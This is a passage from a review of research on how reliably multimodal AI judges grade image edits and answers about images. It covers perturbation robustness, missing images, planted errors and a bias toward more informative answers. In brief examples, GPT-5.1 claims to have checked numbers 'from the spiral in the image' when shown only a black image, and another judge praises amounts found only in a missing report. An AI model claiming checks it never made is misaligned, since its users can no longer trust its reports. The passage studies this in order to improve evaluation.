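*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) addresses two of FRAME's weaknesses in a study of image editing. The judge gets an original picture, an instruction, such as to change an object, and the edited picture, which it rates from 1 to 10 on three qualities. The study uses 1,196 edited pictures and 13 changes that should not affect the ratings, and it includes a baseline for noise and a check that the changes are harmless. Huang and colleagues point out that FRAME had no such check and that MM-JudgeBias largely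 assumed its changes were harmless.

Other AI models did part of the checking, after being tested on pictures in which the researchers had deliberately undone or blurred the edit. People also judged whether each visual change affected the edit, using 30 examples of each change. Only "Yes" counted as a failure, so a change that affected the edit "Slightly" passed.

The next table shows how far the instruction-following rating moved on average, in either direction. The last two rows give the noise levels that an effect has to exceed, one from a control with the change set to zero and the other from regrading 200 pictures.

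| Change | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Border | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Printed text | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Box around the edit | 0.94 | 1.49 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Small sticker | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Noise: control | 0.62 | 1.75 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Noise: grading again | 0.92 | 1.37 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

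For Kimi and Qwen, the sticker moved the rating by about four times the higher noise level, and printed text moved it by about three times. Brightness had a much smaller effect. GPT-5.5's ratings moved nearly as much when it graded the same picture again as they did with text or a sticker, so most of its apparent sensitivity is noise. Gemini's ratings moved less after a change in brightness than with no change, which is puzzling. Its noise may have differed between runs, and it would be unwise to draw conclusions from its figures.

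The ratings for preserving details changed more. With the sticker, GPT-5.5's ratings changed by 1.95 points, against a noise level of 0.91. But a sticker that wasn't in the original picture is arguably a failure to preserve it, so a lower rating would be fair. The human check covered the edit, which can remain intact even when the sticker spoils the rest of the picture.

These sizes don't show whether the ratings went up or down, but they come with a comparison to human ratings, which FRAME lacks. When a change significantly affected a judge's agreement with people, agreement almost always fell, particularly if the change was near the edited region. Some of the shifts in ratings therefore made the judges less accurate.

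### What the picture shows

Judges can also respond to a picture's subject when they should rate only its technical quality, such as sharpness or noise. *Mitigating Perception Bias*, by Chen, Pan and colleagues, compared two groups of distorted pictures that had different subjects but that people rated similar in quality. The model mPLUG-Owl3 consistently gave one group higher ratings, both for photographs and for AI-generated pictures.

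The researchers then gave the model a badly degraded copy of each picture, told it the copy was poor, and asked about the original. On KADID-10k, a collection of 10,125 pictures with various distortions, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.315 to 0.700. This fits the idea that the subject was distorting the ratings, because both versions show the same subject. But the degraded copy also gives the model an example of poor quality, which could help for other reasons, so the whole gain can't be attributed to subject matter. The correlation rose less for the newer DeepSeek-VL2, from 0.800 to 0.822 on a set of photographs and from 0.606 to 0.759 on AI-generated pictures.

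A preference for certain subjects should largely cancel out on a leaderboard where every image generator gets the same instructions. It matters more when developers use quality ratings to filter a collection of images of different subjects, because the filter could discard sharp pictures of one subject and keep blurred pictures of another.

### Altered photographs as evidence

MM-JudgeBias alters the visual evidence and keeps the answer the same. Across all the judges, the mean BC (where 1 means that scores did not change) was 0.835 when the picture's orientation, colour or sharpness was changed, 0.874 when the question or a keyword was printed on the picture, and 0.905 when an unrelated picture was added to a text-only task.

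For an answer that starts at 8 out of 10, those means correspond to average changes of about 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 points. Random variation between runs would produce some of that change. The table gives estimates of each judge's BC from this variation alone. The estimates assume that the starting score is 8, the noise is bell-shaped, and the published variance applies to single scores.

| Judge | Variance between runs | BC from noise alone | Altered picture | Printed text | Unrelated picture |
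|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.0 | at least 0.96 | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.889 | 0.933 | 0.947 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.842 | 0.903 | 0.925 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.820 | 0.891 | 0.814 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.7 | 0.79 | 0.739 | 0.767 | 0.815 |
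| Prometheus-Vision-13B | 2.4 | 0.75 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.781 |
| All judges | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.905 |

LLaVA-Critic-72B, which also barely lowers its scores when the image is missing, had the best BC for all three changes. Gemini 3 Pro came second on altered pictures and printed text. GPT-4.1 mini nearly matched LLaVA-Critic-72B on unrelated pictures, with a BC of 0.972. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came last on the first two changes and Prometheus-Vision-13B on the third.

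Prometheus-Vision-13B had the worst result for unrelated pictures, but its variation between runs would explain all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 looks better on altered pictures, but its scores moved more than twice as much as expected from noise, so it is probably sensitive to the alterations in a way its average rank doesn't show. These estimates are rough because the published variance covers all nine kinds of change together and not every answer starts at 8.

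BC does not measure the direction of a change, so none of these results shows that altering a photograph inflates scores. To test that in the bicycle example, a tester would darken the photograph and check whether the score for "five" rises relative to the score for "four".

### Whether the judge can still read the picture

A lower score after an alteration may be reasonable if the judge can no longer see the detail it needs. This is a serious concern for MM-JudgeBias, because 634 of its 1,804 samples are about text, charts, tables or app screens. A single alteration can turn a table upside down or mirror it, add film grain and compress the file. Every number is still in the table, but the small print may be too hard to read.

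Colour adjustments can cause a similar problem. If the question is which line on a chart is orange, and the adjustment makes the red line look orange too, the correct answer becomes unclear. A colour shift would not matter if the question were how many bicycles there are. Whether an alteration is neutral therefore depends on the question, which a program that picks alterations at random does not take into account.

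A simple check would be to have people answer each question from the altered picture alone. If they give the same answer as before, the detail has survived, and a change in the judge's score is unjustified. If they can't answer, the pair belongs with the breaking changes. Having the judge answer the question too would help separate errors in reading the image from errors in grading. If the judge reads the table correctly in both versions but gives the answer different scores, the problem is in the grading.

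Lost detail probably explains some of the low BC for altered pictures. That would fit the better results for printed text, which affects the original picture much less. Lee and colleagues extend the picture at the bottom to fit the words, so the text should not cover any of the original.

Printed text had little effect beyond noise on most of the judges in the table, whereas in FRAME printing the whole instruction raised the average score in every case. The tasks may explain the difference. In FRAME, the printed instruction describes what the picture should contain, so a judge that confuses words with objects will find a better match. In MM-JudgeBias, the printed question repeats what is already in the prompt and does not indicate whether the answer is right. Printing "five bicycles" under a photograph of four would be a harder test for a judge of answers, because the text would support a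 wrong answer. The two studies also used different judges, and FRAME's had to give a number without writing feedback first.

### Adding a picture that has no bearing on the task

Unrelated pictures had an unusually large effect on Claude Opus 4.5's scores when it ran without reasoning. Its BC of 0.814 corresponds to a shift of about 1.3 points from a starting score of 8, compared with about 0.5 from noise alone. With reasoning, its BC was 0.925, close to the noise level. Claude Sonnet 4.5's BC also rose with reasoning, from 0.834 to 0.921, so reasoning before scoring may help these models ignore the picture.

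In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of distraction with 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket". Thirteen multimodal judges labelled each phrase on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal, once without a picture, once with a picture of the meaning intended in the sentence, and once with a picture of the other meaning. Their instructions were to decide from the sentence alone, so the pictures should not have changed any label.

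Adding the matching picture changed 20.5% of labels, and adding the misleading one changed 19.4%. To see how easily labels changed for other reasons, the researchers kept the picture and deleted the paragraph telling the judge to ignore it, which changed 11.6%. Deleting a paragraph and adding a picture are different kinds of change, so the gap between these rates is only a rough guide to what the picture contributes. The gap was small for GPT-5.2, one of the steadier judges, which changed 10.0% of its labels with the matching picture, 9.1% with the misleading one and 7.7% with the paragraph deleted.

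When a judge's label differed between the two pictures, it moved towards the meaning in the misleading picture only 37% of the time. Omar and colleagues conclude that the presence of a picture matters more than its content. This agrees with MM-JudgeBias, in which GPT-5 mini was almost equally steady with a blank picture and an unrelated one.

Agreement with the human annotators hardly changed either, because about as many labels became right as became wrong. It was 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with the matching one and 54.7% with the misleading one. A leaderboard that averages over many answers would therefore probably not show the effect. A system that accepts or rejects answers one at a time could be affected much more, since a picture might change the verdict on a particular answer.

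## Experiments that remove the image or plant an error

The tests in this section remove the image or make the answer false, so a sound judge should lower its score. Suppose a photograph shows four bicycles, and the answer "There are four bicycles" gets 8 out of 10 both with the photograph and with a black rectangle in its place. The judge must then have based its score on the text alone. If "There are five bicycles" also gets 8 with the photograph, something other than correctness is keeping the score high.

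Whether a judge catches a wrong count matters for framing because catching it gives the judge a reason to mark the answer down, however confidently the answer is worded. The evidence here is also better than the evidence on reworded answers because it all comes from judges that can see images.

### Missing and mismatched evidence

Five of the nine changes in MM-JudgeBias are breaking changes. The table gives the mean BD over all judges, the points an answer starting at 8 would lose at that BD, and the BD of five individual judges. A BD of 1 means every score fell to the bottom of the scale.

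| Change | Mean BD | Points lost from 8 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | GPT-5.1 | LLaVA-Critic-72B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 0.287 | 2.0 | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.049 |
| Question removed | 0.317 | 2.2 | 0.278 | 0.589 | 0.211 | 0.121 | 0.148 |
| Both removed | 0.547 | 3.8 | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.200 | 0.373 | 0.138 |
| Unrelated image | 0.516 | 3.6 | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
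| Unrelated question | 0.976 | 6.8 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 0.992 |

The last row works as a control. When the question had nothing to do with the answer, almost every judge gave scores at the bottom of the scale, so the low values in the other rows don't come from a general tendency to avoid low scores. A judge can detect an unrelated question by comparing the text of the question and the answer, but it has to use the picture to detect an unrelated image. The mean BD for unrelated images was only 0.516.

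The black image lowered some judges' scores far more than others'. Gemini 3 Pro had a BD of 0.912, which would lower an 8 to about 1.6, while GPT-5.1's BD of 0.192 would lower it to about 6.7. Both ran with high reasoning effort. GPT-5.1's BD was nearly the same when the question was missing as well (0.200), which suggests that most of its score came from the answer alone. The black image may not have affected GPT-4.1 mini's scores at all. Its BD was 0.049, and its variation between runs would by itself produce a slightly higher BD, about 0.06, from a starting score of 8.

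General ability predicts these results poorly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a BD of 0.276 on the black image, no better than Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning (0.278), and LLaVA-Critic-72B did worse than the 7B version (0.147 against 0.238). Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's training can strongly affect its reliability as a judge, even when this isn't apparent from its general ability. Reasoning usually helped, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.113 to 0.391, for example, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than the ordinary version (0.177 against 0.336).

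Removing the question is a weaker test than removing the image, because the answer can reveal the question. In one published example, the question asks for the size on the tag of a shirt with white text on a black background. The answer repeats nearly all of this before giving the size as medium. A judge with the photograph can work out the question and check the answer, so a high score is defensible. This probably explains part of Gemini 3 Pro's otherwise surprising 0.278.

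Some of the black-image cases have a similar weakness, even though reviewers were supposed to reject questions that people could answer without the picture. One question says a building is for large-scale logistics and asks whether its facade is more likely to be textured brick or smooth metal. The answer is smooth metal, because warehouses usually have metal cladding. That is a reasonable guess even without the photograph, so a judge could fairly still give it some credit. It is unclear how many questions are like this, so a BD well below 1 isn't always a fault.

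In one published judgment, GPT-5.1 scored a response to a question that asks for a sum of numbers along a spiral, starting again from zero after each 5. The answer is 6, and GPT-5.1 gave it 10 out of 10 both with the picture and with a black image. In its feedback on the black image, it confirmed which numbers followed the last 5 "from the spiral in the image", which it couldn't have checked. One case can't show how often judges invent such checks, but it shows that a judge can mention the image in its justification without having used it.

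In another example, the tester replaced a financial report with a photograph of elephants. Qwen3-VL-30B wrote that the picture showed elephants in water and contained no financial data, but that this did not affect the task. It then praised the answer for identifying the correct amounts, which appeared only in the missing report.

### Whether such answers can be graded at all

One objection to these tests is that no score from 1 to 10 is correct when the image is missing. A judge that must give one may rely on the text because it has nothing else to use, and a high score would then result from requiring a score on that scale.

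Lee and colleagues tested this by letting three judges answer "N/A" when they could not properly assess a response. The table shows how often the judges did so.

| Change | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Question removed | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Both removed | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Unrelated image | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
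| Unrelated question | 0.0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |

The objection mostly fails for the black image. The judges rarely used the option not to score, and the scores they gave were still too high. GPT-5 mini's BD on the answers it scored was 0.123, compared with 0.111 without the option.

The objection is much stronger when both inputs are missing. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL declined to grade about nine in ten of these answers, so the high scores they gave in the main experiment came largely from having no option to decline. Lee and colleagues removed the declined cases before recalculating BD, which leaves only the answers where the judge failed to notice the problem. But declining is arguably the best response and deserves credit. If each refusal counts as a fall to the lowest score, GPT-5 mini's BD rises from 0.337 to about 0.89 with both inputs missing, and from 0.111 to about 0.20 with only the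 image missing.

The paper's argument relies on overall figures. The three judges declined 17.2%, 26.1% and 6.5% of cases, and their average results changed little. These figures include the four neutral changes, where the judges almost never declined, so they obscure the high rates in the table.

Even the black-image result is open to some doubt, because the prompt offered "N/A" for an instruction or response that was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess, and did not mention missing pictures. A judge could find the question and answer clear and decide that "N/A" did not apply. A prompt that listed a missing image as a reason to decline might get many more refusals. The test also left out GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 would decline to grade the answers it scored so generously.

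### Planted errors

Planting an error in the answer avoids ungradable cases, because the judge still has the full question and the real picture. Khan and colleagues did this in FOCUS, a benchmark released in April 2026. It has 4,089 instances in 40 categories, 39 for kinds of error and one for harmless changes. People checked every instance. Of the 3,097 planted errors, 1,844 are in generated pictures and 1,253 are in answers about pictures.

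The answers in FOCUS come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote a good response to each of 600 prompts and then rewrote it to include a particular kind of error. Reviewers compared the two versions and rejected errors that were too obvious. FOCUS therefore measures how well judges catch subtle errors, and judges would probably miss a smaller share of the mistakes in an ordinary set of answers.

| Group | Planted errors | Example |
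|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 500 | Strawberries on a table become raspberries |
| Semantic interpretation | 178 | Bystanders who lean away from an argument now lean forward to take notes |
| Visual reasoning | 388 | A traveller has 30 minutes to catch his train instead of 5 |
| Long-form text | 187 | A story gives black gloves to a woman whose hands are bare |

The train example shows why some of these errors are hard to catch. The altered answer uses the wrong line of the departure board but subtracts the times correctly, so a judge can find the error only by checking the board.

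Four judges graded the answers, all at their highest reasoning setting. The next table gives the share of planted errors that they missed.

| Grading format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, plain prompt | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Single answer, separate qualities | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Pairwise, plain prompt | 13.1% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
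| Pairwise, separate qualities | 11.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |
| With a reference answer | 15.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |

The definition of a miss depended on the format. In single scoring, the judge missed an error if the score stayed the same. In pairwise comparison, it missed one if it did not pick the original as the sole winner. With a reference answer, it missed one only if it gave the false answer full marks, so a judge that took off one point for a completely wrong answer would count as catching the error.

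Pairwise comparison worked best, and asking for separate scores on qualities such as relevance and trustworthiness also seemed to help. A general rubric did not help. In single scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 47.6% of the errors with the rubric, up from 41.6% with the plain prompt.

Errors in generated pictures were harder to catch. With a plain prompt and single scoring, the judges missed between 46.2% and 54.8% of them, and even in pairwise comparison they missed about a third. Violations of physics or common sense, such as a shadow pointing towards the light, were the hardest to catch in both formats. In answers about pictures, the judges did worst on errors of visual grounding and semantic interpretation when using single scoring, and they caught many more of these in pairwise comparison.

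### How much of the detection is real

The results for harmless changes cast doubt on how much these judges really detected. The next table uses the same data to show how often the judge reacted, meaning that its score changed or its verdict registered a difference between the two versions. All figures are for the plain prompt.

| Judge | Single score, error | Single score, harmless | Pairwise, error | Pairwise, harmless |
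|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 56.6% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 56.9% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.4% | 50.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |

GPT-5.4 changed its score after 55.9% of the planted errors and 52.2% of the harmless edits, so a change in its score is almost no evidence that the answer got worse. Pairwise comparison looks no better by this standard, and Claude Opus 4.6 reacted to harmless edits more often than to errors.

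These figures show how often the judge's score changed, but not by how much or in which direction. A planted error might lower an answer's score by four points on average while a paraphrase moved it up or down by one, and the judge would then be much more useful than the table suggests. Some of the harmless edits may also be borderline. But Khan and colleagues published neither the average drops in score nor a baseline from regrading identical answers, so some of the apparent detections are probably random variation. The true rate of missed errors could be much higher than reported.

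The benefit of scoring qualities separately is doubtful for the same reason. A judge that gives several scores counted as missing an error only if none of the relevant scores changed, so it had more chances to catch one. With separate scores, GPT-5.4's misses fell from 44.1% to 28.2%, but the share of harmless edits that did not change its scores also fell, from 47.8% to 28.4%, so its scores may just have changed more often, whether or not the edit was harmful.

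However, some of the misses don't involve a false claim. About 14% of the planted errors in answers (174 of 1,253) make the text vaguer or less detailed but leave what remains largely true. For example, one changes "orange tabby cat" to "feline". A judge assessing only accuracy would be right to keep the score the same. The loss of detail should affect the score only if the instructions also reward detail, as many do.

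The reference answers were also unusually easy to use. In the main test, the reference was the original answer, so it differed from the false one only in the planted error, and a judge could find the error by comparing the wording. When Khan and colleagues generated new references with different wording, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. These small increases suggest that most of the benefit would remain in practice, where the reference and the answer rarely share their wording.

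More reasoning did not reliably help. When judges scored one answer at a time, rating separate qualities against a rubric, they caught more errors at higher reasoning settings, but in pairwise comparison they generally did worse at those settings. In MM-JudgeBias, judges with reasoning usually reacted more strongly to missing evidence. The two results are compatible, because noticing that an image has been blacked out is a different task from finding one wrong detail in a long answer.

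### Errors that the judge names and does not penalise

A judge can also find the error and leave the score unchanged. To check for this, Khan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each of their Gemini judge's written justifications and decide whether the judge had identified a mistake. They then compared the result with the score.

Counting errors as detected when the judge mentioned them only in its justification raised the detection rate slightly. The increase was larger in single scoring, where the judge more often described a mistake without deducting marks. In pairwise comparison, the justification and the verdict usually agreed. This makes sense because a judge that finds a mistake in one of two otherwise identical answers has an obvious reason to pick the other. In single scoring, the judge still has to decide how many points to deduct, and it may deduct none.

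The check is fairly rough, because Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for mention of any mistake in the justification, not necessarily the planted one, and the researchers tested only one judge this way. Still, the elephant photograph clearly shows the same pattern, as does Zhang and Yang's text-only result, in which a Mistral judge listed more defects in flawed proposals but scored them almost the same. In such systems, the scores would not reflect errors that the written feedback mentions.

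### Misreading the picture and ignoring it

When a judge's justification does not mention an error, the judge may have misread the picture, or it may be able to read the picture correctly but have failed to use it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these two cases apart in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML.

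The researchers changed only a visual claim in a correct answer, such as a colour, a count or a position, and kept the reasoning fluent. In the bicycle example, the correct answer might be "There are four bicycles, so at least four people probably rode here," and the altered one "There are five bicycles, so at least five people probably rode here." The logic is equally good in both, so the judge has to check the photograph to tell which is wrong. The judge passed only if it rated the correct answer higher, so a tie counted as a failure.

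The researchers then asked the same judge the visual question without an answer to grade. If the judge got the count wrong, they attributed the failure to misreading. If it got the count right, they concluded that it could see the evidence but had not used it when grading.

| Outcome | Flex-Judge-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Graded correctly | 76.6% | 69.5% |
| Failed, misread the picture | 9.4% | 14.0% |
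| Failed, read the picture correctly | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| All failures | 23.5% | 30.5% |

Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a purpose-built judge, could answer the visual question in 60% of the comparisons it got wrong. In their conference slides, Park and colleagues conclude that following the answer's text is a bigger problem than poor visual perception. The Flex-Judge result supports this conclusion better than the Qwen2.5-VL-7B result, where the difference is only 2.4 points and could easily be due to chance if the sample was small.

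The model in Zou and colleagues' park-bench example failed in the same way. It chose the unsupported name when acting as a judge but answered the question correctly when asked directly.

A second comparison supports the view that these judges rely on the text. When Park and colleagues corrupted both the visual claim and the reasoning, the judges told the bad answer from the good one more than 80% of the time, but accuracy dropped by more than 10% when they corrupted only the visual claim. A judge can spot bad reasoning without looking at the picture, so it could do well on a benchmark full of badly reasoned wrong answers and still miss a well-written answer that gives the wrong count.

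The direct question is only a proxy for what the judge saw while grading. "How many bicycles are there?" directs the model to the detail it needs to check, but a judge grading a whole answer has to decide which claims to check. In some of the second group's failures, the judge may never have looked at the relevant detail, so it would be too strong to say it ignored the evidence. The model can also guess the right answer to the direct question, which would move a failure from the first group to the second.

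The figures also don't show that misreading is less dangerous when it happens. If, hypothetically, Flex-Judge answered 80% of the direct questions correctly, it would have failed in 14.1 of every 80 comparisons where it could read the picture, or about 18%, and in 9.4 of every 20 where it could not, or 47%. It would then be more likely to fail when it misread the picture, and failures after a correct reading would be more common only because it usually read the picture correctly.

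The two failures need different remedies. A stronger model or a sharper image may help a judge that misreads the photograph, but does little for one that already counts four bicycles when asked. A reference answer that gives the count can help both. Without one, the second judge needs a procedure that makes it use what it can see, such as counting the bicycles before it reads the answer.

The table also shows how much each approach could reduce failures. If better vision removed every misreading, Flex-Judge's failures would fall from 23.5% to 14.1% at best, since it might still ignore some of what it could now see. Failures would fall to 9.4% if it always used what it could see. Park and colleagues trained a judge on pairs of this kind, and both types of failure became less common.

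Both judges in the table have only 7 billion parameters, and far stronger ones are now in use. The proportions may be quite different in a model such as GPT-5.4, which missed 44.1% of the errors in FOCUS. Those misses could come from either source, and nobody has published the same split for GPT-5.4.

### From missed errors to framing

These experiments show that a judge's score can stay high without the image or with a false claim in the answer, but none of them measures framing or identifies why the score stays high. The cause could be fluent wording or plausibility. For example, a judge may accept a claim that a fruit stall has raspberries because fruit stalls often do, in which case it would accept the claim just as readily in a clumsy sentence.

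A judge can also miss errors and still give scores that don't change with framing, as may be the case for LLaVA-Critic-72B. If its scores hardly respond to anything, confident wording may not raise them either. Missing errors makes it possible for framing to inflate a judge's scores, but only a test that varies the wording can show whether it does.

FOCUS comes closest to having the material for such a test, because it contains both harmless edits and planted errors, but it lacks the signed score shift for each kind of edit. A stronger design would combine the two changes in one answer. A tester could state the wrong count plainly in one version ("There are five bicycles") and confidently in another ("There are clearly five bicycles"), then have the judge grade both with the photograph and with a black rectangle in its place. If "clearly" added 0.1 points with the photograph and a full point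 without it, the judge would be relying on the wording when it couldn't see the photograph. If "clearly" added a full point in both conditions, the photograph would not reduce the effect of the wording.

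## Analyses of answers already rated by people

Planted errors and reworded answers may not resemble what models write on their own, so another design uses pairs of natural answers that people have already ranked. Researchers group the pairs by a surface property, such as whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer, and compare how often the judge agrees with people in each group. For the bicycle photograph, if people preferred "There are four bicycles" to "There are five bicycles, probably left by customers of a nearby café", the pair would go in the group where they chose the shorter answer. A judge that usually agrees with people when they choose the longer answer, but not when they choose the shorter one, seems to give length too much weight.

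These analyses use answers without rewriting them, so the cases are realistic, but the two answers in a pair can differ in many ways. The longer answer may also be more accurate, clearer or written by a better model. The analyses can therefore show that a judge's disagreements with people correlate with length, but not that length causes them.

### Judging with and without the image

In an April 2026 study, Zou and colleagues applied this design to judges of answers about images. They took 7,756 pairs of answers from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench, a benchmark that keeps only cases where several smaller models made errors. Each judge chose between the two answers in a pair, once with the image and once without it. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human choice.

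| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | MLLM-as-a-Judge, no image | VL-RewardBench, with image | VL-RewardBench, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45% | 65.46% | 61.12% | 57.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92% | 64.94% | 56.25% | 53.71% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.28% | 62.46% | 59.46% | 55.44% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95% | 59.96% | 48.83% | 46.31% |

Adding the image raised GPT-4o's agreement with people by one point on the first benchmark and about three on the second. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are nearly blind to images, but these figures support only the narrower conclusion that the image hardly helped the judges agree with people, because they measure net change. If the image switched 500 of GPT-4o's verdicts from disagreeing with people to agreeing, and 423 the other way, agreement would rise by one point even though 923 verdicts had changed.

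### Informativeness bias

To find out what the judges relied on instead, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair. It saw the question and both answers but not the image, and its instructions were to ignore correctness and consider only helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. The researchers then defined informativeness bias (IB) as a difference between two accuracies, where accuracy means agreement with the human choice:

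IB = accuracy where people chose the more informative answer − accuracy where people chose the less informative answer.

For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, this difference is 85.3 − 26.3 = 59.0 points. The table gives results for five judges on that benchmark, with the plain average of the two accuracies in the last column.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | People chose the more informative answer | People chose the less informative answer | IB (points) | Average of the two groups |
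|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 56% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 60% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 54% |

GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of the pairs where they chose the more informative answer, but in only 26.3% of the pairs where they chose the less informative one. Its overall accuracy is still about 66% (0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3) because the second group made up only 32% of the pairs. When Zou and colleagues removed pairs until the two groups were equal in size, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, not much better than guessing.

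A program that always picked the more informative answer, without using the image, would agree with people on 68% of the original pairs. None of the eight judges in the study did that well with the ordinary prompt, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.63%.

Zou and colleagues consider the balanced mix a better reflection of the judges' real performance, but which mix is more informative depends on how the judge is used. If fuller answers are better two times out of three in some application, 66% is a fair estimate of how often GPT-4o will agree with people there. The balanced figure is more relevant when another model is trained on the judge's verdicts, because training can amplify the judge's bias.

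### How much of the gap is bias

An imperfect judge can have a large IB without favouring detail more than people do, although Zou and colleagues say an unbiased judge should have an IB close to zero. For example, a judge might disagree with people on 33.5% of pairs, as GPT-4o does, but pick the more informative answer exactly as often as they do, in 68% of pairs. Its errors would then split evenly, with about 16.8 per 100 pairs in each direction. It would be wrong on a quarter of the 68 pairs where people prefer the more informative answer and on more than half of the other 32. Its accuracy would therefore be 75% in the first group and 48% in the second, for an IB of about 28 points.

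On this calculation, roughly half of GPT-4o's 59 points come from it preferring detail more than people did. The published accuracies imply that it picked the more informative answer in about 82% of pairs. Phi-4-multimodal did so in about 66%, slightly less often than people, so its IB of 29.5 is not evidence that it overvalues detail.

The groups may also differ in difficulty, and Zou and colleagues do not report a comparison of pairs matched for it. When people reject the fuller answer, it is often because of an error that a judge can find only by checking the picture. But a judge that guessed on these pairs, with no preference for detail, would be right about half the time. GPT-4o was right only 26.3% of the time, so difficulty alone cannot explain its result.

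A judge that overlooks the error might still be following its instructions, which usually reward detail as well as accuracy. Zou and colleagues make the stronger claim that judges choose the fuller answer even when they can recognise the error. In one of their examples, Phi-4-multimodal chose a description of a cat on a "silver" laptop over a plainer one that omitted the colour, but called the laptop black in its own description of the picture.

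The evidence for the stronger claim consists of examples like this one. Zou and colleagues did not publish the share of wrong verdicts in which the judge could answer the question correctly by itself. In Park and colleagues' planted-error tests, two small judges could read the relevant detail in more than half of their failures. This result makes the claim plausible for GPT-4o but does not show how often it holds.

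It is also unclear whether people always chose the less informative answer because it was more correct. They may have preferred some of these answers because they were brief or kept to the question. In those cases, a judge that chose the fuller answer differed from the annotators in preference but did not overlook an error.

Two other results suggest that the judges made some use of the image. The image helped them more when people had chosen the less informative answer, and their IB was up to 18.6 points higher without it. Both results would be expected if the image gives a judge a reason to reject a detailed answer, and they fit poorly with the idea that judges are almost blind.

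### What the researchers checked

GPT-4o was both a judge in the study and the model that labelled informativeness. If it labelled answers as more informative because it preferred them, its IB would be too high. To check the labels, Zou and colleagues had people pick the more informative answer in 100 pairs from each benchmark, using only the text, as GPT-4o had. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs in 91% of the pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94% of those from VL-RewardBench (kappas of 0.82 and 0.88). LLaVA-1.6-34B had an IB of 60.2 on MLLM-as-a-Judge, slightly above GPT-4o's, so agreement with its own labels can't be the main reason for GPT-4o's result.

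The prompt did not allow ties, so GPT-4o had to label one answer as more informative even if the two were equally detailed.

The researchers also recalculated each IB on 160 random subsets of different sizes and found little variation. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from chance or unequal group sizes, but this check does not rule out difficulty as the cause, because a random subset of hard pairs is still hard.

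Finally, the researchers corrected the human choices they considered mistakes. Some were clear mistakes, such as choosing an answer that described a single track in snow covered with many. Others are debatable, such as a published case where the question is which way to push a red car to bring it closer to a flag. Both answers conclude "left", but the longer one has contradictory reasoning, and the researchers counted the annotators' choice of it as an error. Each correction like this moves a pair into the group where the less informative answer is right, so it would be useful to know how many they made and what the IB was before them.

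### After equalising length

More informative answers are usually longer, so informativeness bias could simply be length bias. Zou and colleagues measured length bias the same way, as the judge's accuracy where people chose the longer answer minus its accuracy where they chose the shorter one. Length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, well below each model's informativeness bias.

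They then had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating its content or making it wordier, without adding information. They kept only the pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other in length. The next table shows IB before and after.

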